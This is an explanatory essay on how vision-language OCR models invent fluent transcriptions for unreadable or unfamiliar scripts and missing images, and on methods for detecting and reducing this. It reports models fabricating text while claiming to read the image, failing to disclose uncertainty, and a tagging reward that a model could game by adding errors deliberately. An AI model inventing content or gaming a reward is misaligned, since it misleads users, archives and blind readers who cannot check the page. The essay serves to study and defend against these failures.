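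When the researchers asked for a transcription of a note that didn't exist, Gemini 3 Pro produced a reminder to check the milk's expiration date, and Gemini 2.5 Pro produced an apology. When they asked which language a newspaper was in, Gemini 3 Pro answered Spanish at one reasoning setting and Chinese at another, and both times it quoted invented text from the page.

The researchers report that models introduced such answers with phrases like "Based on the image provided". This adds a second false claim, about the source of the text, which can be false even when the answer is right. On six benchmarks, four models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy when the researchers removed the images, because they could often work out the answer from the question or from prior knowledge. A model that transcribes a famous book, such as the Zohar, partly from memory also misrepresents its source.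 The words might be correct, but the transcription would miss anywhere this copy differs from the usual text, and those differences may be what a scholar wants to know.

GPT-5.1's accuracy fell on all three benchmarks in this part of the study when it was told that the image was missing and that it should guess. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, it did worse in 23 subjects, better in five and equally well in two. Asadi and colleagues suggest that models reason cautiously from the question when told there is no image, but otherwise proceed as though there were one and pick up subtler patterns in the question. They call this account inferential because they didn't examine the models' activations.

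If GPT-5.1 had already accounted for the missing image, telling it that the image was missing should have made little difference. The change therefore suggests that its confident descriptions came more from failing to check for an image than from concealing that there was none. The evidence is limited because the added instruction also asked for a guess and a reason, and either request could have affected accuracy.

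### Are OCR models indifferent to whether they can read?

Unlike a missing image, a page of N'Ko gives the model something to see, and the page's appearance seems to influence which script the model writes. But a model can respond to how a page looks and still produce a transcription regardless of whether it is correct. Checking whether the model stops more often on pages it can't read than on pages it can would test this.

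Figures from Kargaran and colleagues allow a rough comparison of how often models return nothing rather than text in the wrong script. dots.ocr failed to write in the correct script 84.2% of the time, and half of those failures were empty outputs. Only about 1.1% of such failures were empty for GPT-4.1, 0.6% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, and practically none for olmOCR-2. Indifference therefore describes olmOCR-2's behaviour well, but dots.ocr returns nothing too often for the description to fit. The comparison leaves out misreadings in the correct script and any written refusals.

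These percentages describe what the models do, but not why. olmOCR-2 may have no internal signal that it can't read a page, in which case its wrong transcription is a mistake. Or it may have such a signal, but its training never taught it to stop in response. For most of the models in GlotOCR Bench, the evidence supports calling the output indifferent in the behavioural sense, but doesn't show whether the models could have done better with the information they had.

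### Measuring honesty by counting refusals

*MoHoBench*, a study by Zhu, Duan and colleagues presented at the AAAI artificial-intelligence conference in 2026, treats honesty as distinct from accuracy. Hallucination concerns whether the content is true, while honesty concerns whether a model recognises and communicates the limits of what it knows.

Researchers tested 28 models on 12,158 questions that could not be answered from the accompanying images. Some questions needed information from outside the image, such as why a group of elephants had gathered near water. Others assumed something false, were too vague, or asked for a subjective judgement. The models refused only 21.3% of the questions on average, even though the researchers counted indirect expressions of uncertainty as refusals. Refusal rates ranged from 7.4% for QVQ-72B to 55.3% for Llama-3.2-90B, and larger models were only slightly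 more likely to refuse.

The average is low partly because of how the questions were selected. The researchers kept only questions that at least three of five strong models tried to answer, so 21.3% is not an estimate for unanswerable questions in general.

Refusals are also an imperfect measure of honesty. A model that refused everything would score 100%. A model with no sign that a question was unanswerable would score the same as one that had a sign and ignored it, so the test can't distinguish a mistake from a failure to disclose. About a third of the questions were subjective or philosophical. One asked whether a photograph of elephants evokes a sense that all living things are connected, and it is hardly dishonest to answer "yes" to that.

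Zhu and colleagues also tested damaged images, which makes this part of the study more relevant to OCR. They added two kinds of random noise to the images for 1,000 of the questions and retested five models. Both kinds of noise reduced refusals in all five, by 1.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Changing the contrast had mixed effects. The researchers suggest that a noisy image leaves enough visible patterns to give a false impression of understanding. Sharp letters in an unfamiliar script might give the same impression.

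However, these questions had no answer in the image even before the researchers added noise, so the experiment doesn't show what models do when damage makes an answerable question unanswerable. Unfamiliar scripts raise a further difficulty, because the answer is on the page and someone else could read it. The model would have to detect its own inability to read the script, whereas in MoHoBench it only had to detect that the image lacked the information.

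### Does the instruction excuse the model?

GlotOCR Bench's instruction to add no commentary partly excuses the models. The user had limited what they could disclose, with good reason, since stray remarks can corrupt a dataset. The request also implied that the page contained text the model could transcribe. Asadi and colleagues found that such implications matter. The same models detected a missing image more often in chat applications than through programming interfaces, but stating that there was one attachment removed most of the difference.

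However, an instruction to leave out commentary is not a request for invented text. The model could still have returned nothing, as dots.ocr often did, or written "[illegible]". Editors treat such a mark as part of a transcription because it records the state of the text at that point. A very literal reading of the instruction might rule out the mark, but few people who wanted a Khmer page transcribed would rather have Hindi text than a gap.

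An empty output is less informative than a written warning because it could mean that the page was blank, the software crashed or the model couldn't read the script. But it makes no false claim about the words on the page, so it is more honest than an invented transcription when the instruction doesn't allow a warning. The instruction is therefore a better excuse for leaving out an explanation than for inventing text.

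It is unclear how much of the behaviour the instruction causes. Pramono and colleagues found that some models abstained much more often when the prompt allowed "I don't know". Vohra's form also offered a clear way to decline, and the models used it in most cases, although the prompt falsely stated that there was an image. This may be one reason they invented far fewer answers than the models in the mirage study, but the two studies also used different models and questions. A more emphatic prompt doesn't necessarily reduce invented answers. When Asadi and colleagues told models to base their statements on the visual evidence, most of the models described missing images even more often, in 90–100% of cases.

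### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, as it explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. One of the five is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about".

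If a model has a sign that it can't read a page but transcribes it anyway, it falls short of this standard. A model with no such sign has no uncertainty to report, so it is less clear that it falls short. "Care", another of the five values, covers that case better. Newsroom America describes it as including work that people can rely on, and they can't rely on an invented transcription, whatever happened inside the model.

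The new Spec also bears on the instruction to add no commentary. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage criticising a model that "follows instructions only literally" for failing people in situations they didn't anticipate. The passage also warns against a model that "privately decides" what someone really wants. Marking a page as unreadable avoids both problems because it lets the user decide what to do next. Mowshowitz also explains that users can explicitly override some of the Spec's principles. If its guidance on uncertainty is among them, a user could waive the warning, though a general request for no commentary probably wouldn't do so.

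A published standard doesn't show how models behave. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". GPT-4.1's results in GlotOCR Bench predate the October revision, so they can't show whether newer models meet the revised standard.

Anthropic sets out its aims for Claude in a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's emphasis on principles and rules. An emphasis on character suggests comparing the model with a conscientious human copyist. A copyist who couldn't read Khmer, and had been told to return only the text, would hand back a blank sheet rather than fill it with Hindi. But the copyist would know that he couldn't read Khmer, and nobody has yet shown that the models have equivalent knowledge.

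## How do these errors escape notice, and what catches them?

People mostly run OCR on pages they don't plan to read in full, so an invented transcription can stay in use for years before anyone compares it with the page. Active History's *The AI-Enabled Boom in Document Transcription* (2026) describes how archives and libraries are adopting VLMs, and argues that most historians would benefit from searchable collections. But a historian who searches for a name won't find a page where the model wrote a different name in its place, and nothing in the results will show that the page is missing.

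### Invented names in a Uruguayan archive

*When Low CER is Not Enough* tested 17 OCR systems on 175 typewritten pages from an archive of more than three million, most of them from Uruguay's military dictatorship of 1973–1985. Historians and human-rights investigators use such records to identify victims. VLMs did best by the usual measure, character error rate (CER). Qwen 3.6, with reasoning mode on, had a median CER of 1.72%, compared with 5.74% for the best traditional system and 11.86% for Tesseract. Qwen's mean CER was much higher, at 11.17%, because it failed badly on a few pages.

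The researchers then compared the transcriptions with the pages. In lists of names, some VLMs had added people who weren't on the page. Elsewhere, they had replaced one person or country with another, usually where the print was clear. In one area where the text was unrecoverable, most of the VLMs shown wrote plausible words, although the prompt told them to mark unreadable text as "[ilegible]".

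These errors barely affect the character error rate (CER). If a model replaces a ten-letter surname with another of the same length on a 2,000-character page, the CER rises by at most half a percentage point. The study shows that a transcription with a low CER can still contain invented names, but it didn't count how often each kind of error occurred.

The pages were in Spanish, which the models knew well. On an unfamiliar script, the character error rate (CER) would be high enough to reveal the problem, but calculating it requires a correct transcription, which an archive doesn't have for the pages it is trying to transcribe.

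### Users who cannot see the page

Blind people use AI to read labels, letters and screens, and they can't glance at the original to check the answer. *When AI sounds certain, blind users have to trust it* (Hildebrandt, 2026) reports on a study by researchers at the University of Copenhagen and Heriot-Watt University. They surveyed 106 people, discarded the answers of those without a visual impairment, and used the rest to design five tests based on everyday tasks. They then ran 13 freely available models on these tests, which deliberately included some images and videos without enough information for a reliable answer.

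The models did best on simple questions about clear images. On harder ones, they often filled gaps with plausible but wrong answers and gave no sign of doubt. Anders Søgaard, one of the lead researchers, told Hildebrandt that "the most difficult questions receive the most confident answers". The article gives no figures showing how large this effect was. As an example of the danger, it describes a woman who asks an AI which of two nearly identical medicine boxes to take and learns only later that the answer was wrong.

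Most of the models also struggled to read Braille from photographs. In GlotOCR Bench, Kargaran and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite wrote Braille characters for 88 of 100 Braille texts, but none of its transcriptions was even nearly perfect. Braille is unusual because a blind user may want the ordinary letters that the dots stand for, yet the benchmark would count a correct reading in Latin letters as a cross-script hallucination.

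### Has invented text entered training data?

Developers also use OCR to collect text for training language models, and for rare languages scanned books may be the main source. Older OCR services publish a list of supported languages, which warns people collecting text when a language isn't covered. In *IndicLLMSuite* (2024), for example, researchers collecting text in Indian languages left out documents in Kashmiri, Sindhi, Bodo and several other languages because Google's OCR service didn't support them. A VLM returns text for those documents too, so the people collecting it get no such warning.

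These errors could spread through public datasets. Hugging Face's *FinePDFs* (2025) describes the largest public collection of text from PDFs, with about three trillion tokens from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Hugging Face transcribed scanned documents for it with RolmOCR, a VLM that mostly wrote in the wrong script in GlotOCR Bench.

A program called GlotLID identified the language of each page from its transcription. If RolmOCR transcribed an N'Ko page in Arabic letters, GlotLID would receive only those letters and might label the page as Persian, which would add it to the Persian data. The developers set a minimum confidence for each language, which would remove some of these pages but probably not those with the most fluent transcriptions. They noticed that RolmOCR often invented text for pages with little or no writing, and Hugging Face used another VLM to find and discard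 such pages.

Some of the collection's totals look suspicious. It has 6.0 billion tokens labelled as Dagbani, a language of northern Ghana, 5.0 billion as Gilaki, from northern Iran, and 4.7 billion as Kirmanjki, from eastern Turkey. Each is larger than the total for Tamil, which has tens of millions of speakers. Much of this text is probably in other languages or garbled. But the developers don't explain the totals, and faulty text could also have come from the PDFs they processed without OCR.

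*EngGPT2* (2026) describes a language model trained partly on the collection's Italian documents. Italian is a well-supported language, so this shows only how invented text could enter a model's training data.

Faulty OCR has reached the training data of at least one poorly served language. In *Agaram 2.5B*, Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane (2026) describe building a Tamil language model, partly from scanned books. When they reviewed examples meant to teach an earlier version to answer questions, they found garbled source passages. Of 60 passages from archive.org scans, 37 were unusable. These errors seem to have come mostly from traditional OCR. Cross-script hallucinations from VLMs are a plausible risk to the training data of rare languages, but nobody appears to have shown that any have entered it.

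If it does happen, it would do the most harm to languages with few digital texts. A million invented words could be a large part of everything available in such a language, though they would make no difference to a trillion words of English. *Mobilizing the Archive* used dots.ocr to extract translated sentence pairs from archival documents in such languages, so any invented sentence could become an example of how to translate those languages.

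### Filters that examine only the text

Developers usually clean OCR text with filters that don't compare it with the page. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), which describes a collection of Polish writing from before 1918, used four simple rules to flag words with a symbol inside them, a digit joined to a letter, a capital after a lowercase letter, or at least four letters but no vowel. The rules flagged 1.83% of the words in scanned books and 0.26% of those in clean transcriptions, so the researchers estimated the true rate of damage as the difference, 1.57%.

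Such rules work for the garbled text that traditional OCR produces, but a fluent invented sentence breaks none of them. Adding a few thousand such sentences would even lower the measured rate of damage. *Common Corpus* (2025) describes a more sophisticated tool, a small language model trained on about 1,000 hand-labelled documents to mark likely errors. It can use the context of each word, but it can't check whether a sensible sentence is actually on the page.

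Kumaresan and colleagues found that even ordinary OCR errors could get past this kind of filter. Checking words against a Tamil word list didn't separate damaged passages from clean ones, because changing a letter often produced another real word. An AI judge also failed to catch a passage in which 236 of 242 consonants had become the same letter. It gave the question and answer based on that passage a score of 0.97, because the answer faithfully copied the only readable part.

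Repetition is easier to detect. Van Strien compressed the last 500 bytes of each output, since repeated text compresses unusually well. This test found 736 of 749 outputs that had ended in a loop, with 51 false alarms among about 40,000 normal pages. The test would miss a model that invented one sentence and stopped.

### Comparing the output's script with the page's

If a catalogue records that a book is in Khmer, a program can check whether the transcription is too by counting the characters from each script. This takes almost no compute and catches most hallucinations in the wrong script.

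The results for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite in GlotOCR Bench show how much gets through. Averaged over the 158 scripts, 22.6% of its outputs were in the right script and would pass. To find the share that were nearly perfect, we can weight its score in each resource tier by the number of scripts:

(1 × 95.3 + 9 × 82.7 + 148 × 7.7) / 158 = 12.5%.

In total, 22.6% of the outputs were in the right script and 12.5% were nearly perfect. A nearly perfect output must be in the right script, so about 10 in every 100 outputs would pass the script check despite being misread. The check would reject 77 in every 100, which is almost nine-tenths of the bad outputs, but 45% of the outputs it accepted would be wrong. The same calculation for other models gives the following percentages.

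| Model | Passes the check | Nearly perfect | Passes but misread | Misread share of those that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22.6 | 12.5 | 10.1 | 45 |
| dots.ocr | 15.8 | 12.3 | 3.5 | 22 |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 11.8 | 67 |
| olmOCR-2 | 14.4 | 4.5 | 9.9 | 69 |
| RolmOCR | 13.3 | 4.3 | 9.0 | 68 |

"Misread" here means a character error rate (CER) above 5%, so some of these outputs would still be useful. For Gemini, though, about 90% of them are in low-tier scripts. More than half come from ten scripts, including Cherokee, Syriac and Braille, in which Gemini usually wrote the right characters but never produced a nearly perfect transcription. In a library of mostly English books, by contrast, nearly everything that passed would be right.

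The check can't distinguish languages that share a script. *From Zero to OCR* (2026) found that none of six widely used OCR engines supported Kashmiri as of October 2026, although some supported Urdu, Persian or Uyghur. All four languages use forms of Arabic script, so a Kashmiri page transcribed as Urdu would pass. Misread Rashi type would also pass, because it has the same code points as square Hebrew. A stricter check could look for letters that Kashmiri has and Urdu lacks, because a long page without any of them would be suspicious.

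A check that is too strict causes false alarms. Kumaresan and colleagues at one point rejected scanned works with too small a share of Tamil characters. This removed 1,462 works, most of them illustrated books, and 506 of these contained more than 50,000 Tamil characters.

### Identifying the script from the image

When nobody has recorded a document's script, a separate classifier can try to identify it from the image. The program then compares the classifier's answer with the script of the transcription. This could work even for scripts that no model can read, because identifying a script is much easier than transcribing it.

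However, a standard classifier can name only the scripts it was trained on. It computes a score z for each of them and converts the scores to probabilities:

P(script k | image) = exp(z_k) / Σ exp(z_j),

where the sum runs over all the scripts in its list. The probabilities always add up to 1, so a page in a script that isn't on the list still gets an answer, and sometimes a confident one. Ovadia and colleagues saw this when networks trained on digits confidently classified letters. If N'Ko is missing from the list, the classifier may choose Arabic for the same reasons that a VLM does. The two would then agree, and the page would pass.

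A longer list of scripts would help the classifier. Kargaran and colleagues reserve their benchmark for testing but let others use their software to generate training images in the same scripts. But most rare scripts have only one suitable font, so a classifier might learn to recognise the font instead of the script and then fail on a manuscript. An "unknown" category could also help, if the developers test it on scripts they left out of training.

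False alarms are also hard to avoid when a script is rare. Suppose a library has a million pages, 100 of them in N'Ko, and uses a classifier that is right 99% of the time on every script. The classifier would identify 99 of the N'Ko pages but also give the wrong script for about 10,000 others, so only about one alarm in 100 would be for an N'Ko page. Combining the results for all the pages of a book would remove most of the false alarms, since books rarely change script partway through.

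### Reading the page several times

*Where the Readings Disagree* (Mattingly, 2026) describes a program that transcribes a manuscript page five times and highlights the words on which the readings differ. A VLM usually writes its most probable token at each step, which would give the same text every time, so the program picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities, adjusted to favour the likelier ones. It then takes the reading most similar to the other four as a reference, aligns the others with it, and scores each word by the share of readings that contain it. It flags words that appear in fewer than half of the readings.

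Mattingly tried it on a page of tenth-century Latin, using a small model trained on about 33,000 medieval manuscript pages. All five readings agreed on 71 of the 96 words, and 11 words scored below 50%. A scholar correcting the page could start with those 11. Mattingly points out that the reference is only the most typical reading and may be wrong.

Repeated readings agree on an error when the model is confident in it. If a wrong word has a 98% chance of appearing in each reading, five readings will all contain it about 90% of the time (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90). If the chance is 60%, they will all contain it only 8% of the time. Comparing readings is another way to measure the model's token probabilities, so it misses the same confident mistakes.

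If the model invents text when it reads an unfamiliar script, a small difference near the start could lead to a completely different sentence, and the five readings would disagree almost everywhere. If it consistently replaces each letter with a familiar lookalike, as it might when reading Lisu as Latin, the readings could agree perfectly. Nobody appears to have tested which failure is more common.

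### Releasing only stable readings

Instead of sampling different tokens, a program can change the image slightly and see whether the transcription changes. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Risk Control for Vision-Language Model OCR*, give the model five versions of an image: the original and four that they have shifted, cropped or rescaled a little. They discard any reading that is too long for the visible text. If s is the most common of the n remaining readings, they calculate

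q = (number of readings identical to s) / n

and Δ, the average edit distance between s and all n readings, as a fraction of the length of the longer text. In the standard setting, the program releases s only if at least three readings remain, no other reading is equally common, q is at least 0.5 and Δ is at most 0.4. Otherwise, it withholds the text so that a person or another system can check it.

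For example, if four of five readings of a sign are OPEN and the fifth is OPEM, q is 0.8. The fifth reading has one wrong letter in four, so Δ is 0.25 / 5, or 0.05, and the program releases OPEN.

The table shows results on 3,000 images of single words. The last column shows a simpler method that accepts outputs with a high average token probability, with the threshold set to release about the same share of outputs. The CER is uncapped here.

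| Model | Share released (%) | CER, all outputs (%) | CER, stable outputs (%) | CER, high-probability outputs (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Phi3 | 89.5 | 110.5 | 8.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma3 | 94.9 | 7.4 | 3.7 | 7.6 |
| GLM-OCR | 95.7 | 6.3 | 4.0 | 4.4 |

Stability was a better guide than token probability for all three models, though only slightly for GLM-OCR. Checking stability took about 4.5 times as long as a single reading. The largest gain came from removing LLaVA-Phi3's runaway outputs, but 23% of the text released for that model still contained an error.

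The measure of severe errors that Gong and colleagues emphasise is a poor guide to fluent substitutions. It counts outputs with a character error rate (CER) of at least 200%, which is possible only when the output is at least twice as long as the true text. A wrong word of the right length therefore never counts as severe, however misleading it is.

The tests used short pieces of text from photographs, and Gong and colleagues leave a wider range of languages to future work. A model that can't read a Gujarati word still can't read it after the word moves by a few pixels, so it could give the same misreading for all five versions. GLM-OCR would be a good model to test, because it never wrote Gujarati script for the benchmark's Gujarati texts. If the method worked on unfamiliar scripts, it would withhold nearly all of GLM-OCR's outputs for those texts.

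If each of the 1,000 characters on a page had a 1% chance of changing between versions, two readings of the whole page would almost never be identical, so a program would have to compare them line by line instead. For a blind user, a phone could compare readings from several photographs of the same label and prompt the user to take another when they differed.

### Comparing different models

Comparing transcriptions from two models can expose these errors. The second model may be able to read a script that the first can't, and even when both invent text, they may invent different text. In the Uruguayan study, different VLMs wrote different words for the same unreadable area, so anyone comparing the transcriptions would have seen that at least some of the words were wrong.

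But models can also share an error. OvisOCR2 and three other models wrote the same stock sentence for a blank page, so comparing their outputs would not have exposed the mistake. Models are more likely to share errors when they have similar training data or when one has learned from another's transcriptions, as OvisOCR2 did from PaddleOCR-VL-1.5. *When Low CER is Not Enough* suggests combining VLMs with traditional systems, which may fail in different places. Many rare scripts, though, have no traditional system.

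Disagreement between models doesn't show which one is right. If a library kept only the Thaana transcriptions on which dots.ocr and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite agreed, it would throw away all the good ones, because only dots.ocr can read the script. Comparing models is more useful when the library already knows which one reads the script best, but then it needs the comparison less.

### Tying each word to a place on the page

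Some models report where on the page they found each piece of text. In *GutenOCR*, Heidenreich, Elliott and colleagues (2026) trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL to return each line with the coordinates of a box around it. When a reviewer displays the boxes over the scan, invented text may appear as a box over blank paper, and missing text as a line without a box. The reviewer can also ask the model where a given phrase is, and the model should return an empty list if the phrase isn't there.

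The training roughly doubled the larger model's overall score for reading and locating text, from 0.40 to 0.82, on 10,500 business and scientific pages, but Heidenreich and colleagues did not test rare scripts. According to Active History, HunyuanOCR can give coordinates for individual words, which lets a search program highlight a result on the scan. Historians then see the original word whenever they open a result.

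Bounding boxes reveal text that has no source on the page, but they don't reveal misreadings, because a misread word can still be in the right box. On a page of N'Ko, a model could draw a perfect box around every line and fill each one with invented Arabic. A reviewer who knew neither script might still notice that the letters looked different. If the output was in N'Ko letters, the reviewer could find a word that appears several times on the page and check that it is transcribed the same way each time. A blind user can't make either check because both require seeing the page.

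### Checking a sample by hand

Every automatic check can accept bad text or reject good text, and only someone who reads the script can find out how often, by comparing a sample with the pages. Kumaresan and colleagues did something similar when they checked 194 of their filter's decisions by hand. One rule had rejected 41 of these passages, of which 37 were usable. The rule had seemed safe because the team had measured only how rarely it rejected clean text, without reading what it rejected.

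The sample can be small. If 5% of a library's accepted pages were badly wrong, a random sample of 59 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. A reader who found no bad pages among the 59 could be fairly confident that the true rate was below 5%. The library should draw a separate sample for each script, because good results on thousands of Hindi pages are not evidence that the model read a few hundred Ol Chiki pages correctly.

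For the rarest scripts, the hardest part may be finding someone who can read them. If nobody is available, a library can publish the scans without a transcription, or keep the transcription out of its search index until somebody has checked it.

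## Can models be taught to say that they cannot read?

If a model marked the words it was unsure of, a library would have far less to check by hand. Researchers have trained models to do this on blurred and damaged text. Others have changed how an already trained model chooses its tokens, or taught models additional scripts. Nobody appears to have tested whether a model that learns to mark doubtful words on a blurred English page will also mark them on a sharp page of N'Ko.

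### Training a model to tag its doubtful words

In *Teaching VLMs to Admit Uncertainty in OCR from Lossy Visual Inputs*, Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained models to transcribe a damaged page in full and tag the words they had probably got wrong, so the reader still gets the model's best guess, but with a warning. Paper Notes' summary of the research, which has the same title, explains the training in detail.

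In the first stage, the researchers ran an existing model on damaged pages, compared its output with the true text, and put tags around the errors. If the true word was "Lisbon" and the model wrote "London", the training example kept "London" and tagged it. Tagging the correct word instead would have trained the model to write something it couldn't see. This stage used 48,000 pairs of images and text, including some ordinary transcriptions to preserve accuracy.

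The second stage is reinforcement learning on 107,520 artificially damaged images of text from Project Gutenberg, a free library of e-books. The reward is

R = max(0, (1 − e) + λ × η × e × F).

Here e is the error rate of the transcription, from 0 to 1. F measures how well the tags match the errors by combining precision (the share of tagged words that are wrong) with recall (the share of wrong words that are tagged), giving more weight to precision. λ is 0.9, and η is normally 1 but drops to one half when the output is much longer or shorter than the true text.

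A model might tag everything or nothing to game such a reward. The formula gives the following rewards for a page with 16% of its words wrong.

| Tags | Precision | Recall | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0% | 0.84 |
| Around every word | 16% | 100% | 0.87 |
| Around most errors, with some false alarms | 77% | 62% | 0.95 |
| Around the errors only | 100% | 100% | 0.98 |

The model could also learn to make obvious mistakes, because they are easy to tag. Setting λ to 1 removed the penalty for perfectly tagged errors. The tags then matched the errors better, but word accuracy fell from 0.839 to 0.767. Without η, the model shortened its output and used tags to cover the missing text, and accuracy fell to 0.782.

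With λ set to 0.9, each extra error lowers the highest possible reward, but the model can still sometimes raise its actual reward by making more errors. Suppose the model gets four words wrong in a ten-word line and tags two of them, along with two correct words. The reward is 0.78. Misspelling the two correct words it tagged would raise the reward to 0.89, because the tags would match the errors better. The accuracy of 0.839 suggests that the model made little use of this.

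The researchers tested the result on Blur-OCR, a set of 2,048 damaged images. The F1 score in the table gives precision and recall equal weight and runs from 0 to 1.

| Model | F1 for marking wrong words | Word accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.039 | 0.734 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.163 | 0.826 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.205 | 0.733 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, flagged by token probabilities | 0.410 | 0.840 |
| Five models compared | 0.491 | 0.826 |
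| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained to tag | 0.685 | 0.839 |

Training improved the warnings with almost no loss of accuracy, although the general-purpose models in the comparison are now old. Reinforcement learning without the first stage gave an F1 of only 0.009, presumably because the model hardly ever produced a valid pair of tags to reward.

### Leaving unreadable characters blank

He, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Believing?*, rewarded a model for leaving gaps in place of illegible characters. They blurred or covered parts of identity cards, receipts and other documents. The model had to write every character a person could still recognise, and a space for each one that nobody could. If something covers the "ti" in "Beautiful", the right output is "Beau  ful". The reward combined separate scores for clear characters, unclear characters and the final text.

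The trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.05 out of 100 on KIE-HVQA, the researchers' 400-question test. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 35.03 and GPT-4o scored 30.21. Most of the gain came from training on examples, which raised the score to 52.20 before reinforcement learning.

The comparison probably exaggerates the difference in reading ability. GPT-4o scored only 22.78 on the clear characters, which should be easy, so the scores may partly reflect how well each model followed the test's unusual answer format. A space is also a poor warning because readers and programs cannot distinguish it from an ordinary gap between words.

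### Restricting the output to the expected script

Training isn't always possible, so Karamolegkou and colleagues tried several ways of changing the output of already trained models on their Greek and Arabic pages. One was a script mask, which at each step removes every token containing characters from outside the expected script, except spaces, permitted punctuation and control tokens such as the end token. The model then chooses from the remaining tokens.

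The table shows how the mask changed the median character error rate (CER), in percentage points.

| Model | Greek | Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| LightOnOCR-1B | +64.5 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-OCR | +12.0 | +79.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +74.7 | +0.09 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +57.5 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +62.1 | +0.11 |

The mask did little for most models in Arabic because they rarely wrote in another script there. The damage in Greek is harder to explain. Karamolegkou and colleagues point out that the mask left Qwen3-VL-2B with far fewer tokens for Greek than for Arabic. But DeepSeek-OCR also had fewer for Greek, and it did much worse in Arabic.

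Page layout may have contributed. The Greek images were whole pages, many with Latin notes and page numbers, while the Arabic images were single lines. The mask blocked Latin letters and digits, so a model that tried to transcribe a note would have had to write something else. Layout wouldn't explain why DeepSeek-OCR failed in Arabic, and the researchers didn't test whether it had an effect.

A mask that limits output to the expected script could make errors on an unfamiliar script harder to catch, because invented text would appear in that script. Naming the script can have the same effect. A strict mask would also stop the model from writing "[illegible]", which is in Latin letters.

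### Strengthening the influence of the image

Contrastive decoding compares the model's predictions with and without good visual information, then favours the tokens that the image supports. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (2023) introduced one version, VCD, after finding that models invented more objects as images became noisier. For each token, VCD computes

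score = (1 + α) × ℓ(clean image) − α × ℓ(noisy image),

where ℓ is the token's logit, the number that the model converts into a probability. Karamolegkou and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose that the right letter has a logit of 2.0 with the clean image and 0.5 with the noisy one, while a letter that merely fits the sentence has 2.5 and 2.4. Ordinary decoding would choose the wrong letter. VCD gives the right one 3.5 and the wrong one 2.6. A further rule excludes tokens that were very unlikely with the clean image.

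M3ID removes the image instead of adding noise:

score = (1 + w) × ℓ(image) − w × ℓ(no image).

This is equivalent to adding w times a token's image gain to its log-probability. The weight w starts near zero and grows as the model writes, because language models tend to rely less on the image as their output gets longer. With this study's settings, w reached its maximum of 0.5 after about 20 tokens.

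The table shows the change in median CER. The M3ID run for olmOCR-2 in Arabic was incomplete.

| Model | VCD, Greek | VCD, Arabic | M3ID, Greek | M3ID, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B | +0.25 | −2.95 | −1.06 | +7.76 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +0.13 | −0.50 | −1.73 | +2.91 |
| olmOCR-2-7B | +1.31 | +0.55 | +2.30 | – |

For the two Qwen models, VCD helped in Arabic and made no statistically significant difference in Greek, while M3ID helped in Greek and hurt in Arabic. Neither method helped olmOCR-2. A library would therefore have to test each combination of model and script before using either method.

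Both methods can only amplify information that the model already gets from the image. If the model can't tell one Khmer letter from another, the image doesn't make any of them more likely than the others, and the contrast doesn't help. If the model misreads the image, for example by writing Lisu letters as identical-looking Latin ones, the contrast could make the wrong letters more likely. M3ID is also weakest at the start of the output, where the model may settle on the wrong script.

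Karamolegkou and colleagues also tried withholding any output that was too long compared with the true text. This didn't improve any system's median error in either language. In Greek, it improved the score of at most one page per system and worsened the scores of 9 to 12. CER doesn't count withholding a bad transcription as a success, so the result is weak evidence of whether readers would have been better off without it. The method also requires the length of the correct transcription, which a library doesn't have, and it can't detect invented text of a normal length.

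### Teaching the model more scripts

A more direct remedy is to train the model on the script it can't read. Developers can do this cheaply with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. If W is a large table of weights, the adapted model uses

W + BA,

where B and A are much smaller tables. For a table of 4,000 by 4,000 weights, a correction of rank 8 has 64,000 numbers to learn instead of 16 million.

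In *OmniOCR*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) adapted RolmOCR to four kinds of writing from China using a version of LoRA that adjusts the size of the correction in each layer. The figures are accuracy in per cent.

| Characters | Number of classes | RolmOCR, no training | Ordinary LoRA | All weights trained | OmniOCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan digits | 10 | 29.3 | 80.5 | 89.2 | 90.4 |
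| Shui | 12 | 49.6 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| Ancient Yi | 30 | 22.1 | 82.4 | 90.5 | 89.6 |
| Dongba | 30 | 36.5 | 89.8 | 94.6 | 95.3 |

These gains are large, but each image showed a single character from a short list. The full Yi collection has 2,922 different characters and the Dongba collection has 1,404. Reading a page of either script would be much harder than choosing among 30 characters.

Artificial images can also teach a model to read whole words. Liu and colleagues cite earlier research in which VLMs trained on 60,000 artificial images of Manchu words reached 93.1% accuracy on real manuscripts. *Beyond Atomic Characters* (2026) trains a model to match strokes and other parts of characters with visual features, using artificial text in which those parts are labeled. It reports improvements over strong OCR systems on an 11-language test, particularly for scripts with complex characters.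 In *Multilingual OCR-Aware Fine-Tuning* (2026), Xu, Liu and colleagues at Meta combined about five million artificial samples with LoRA, and report more complete transcriptions and less invented text.

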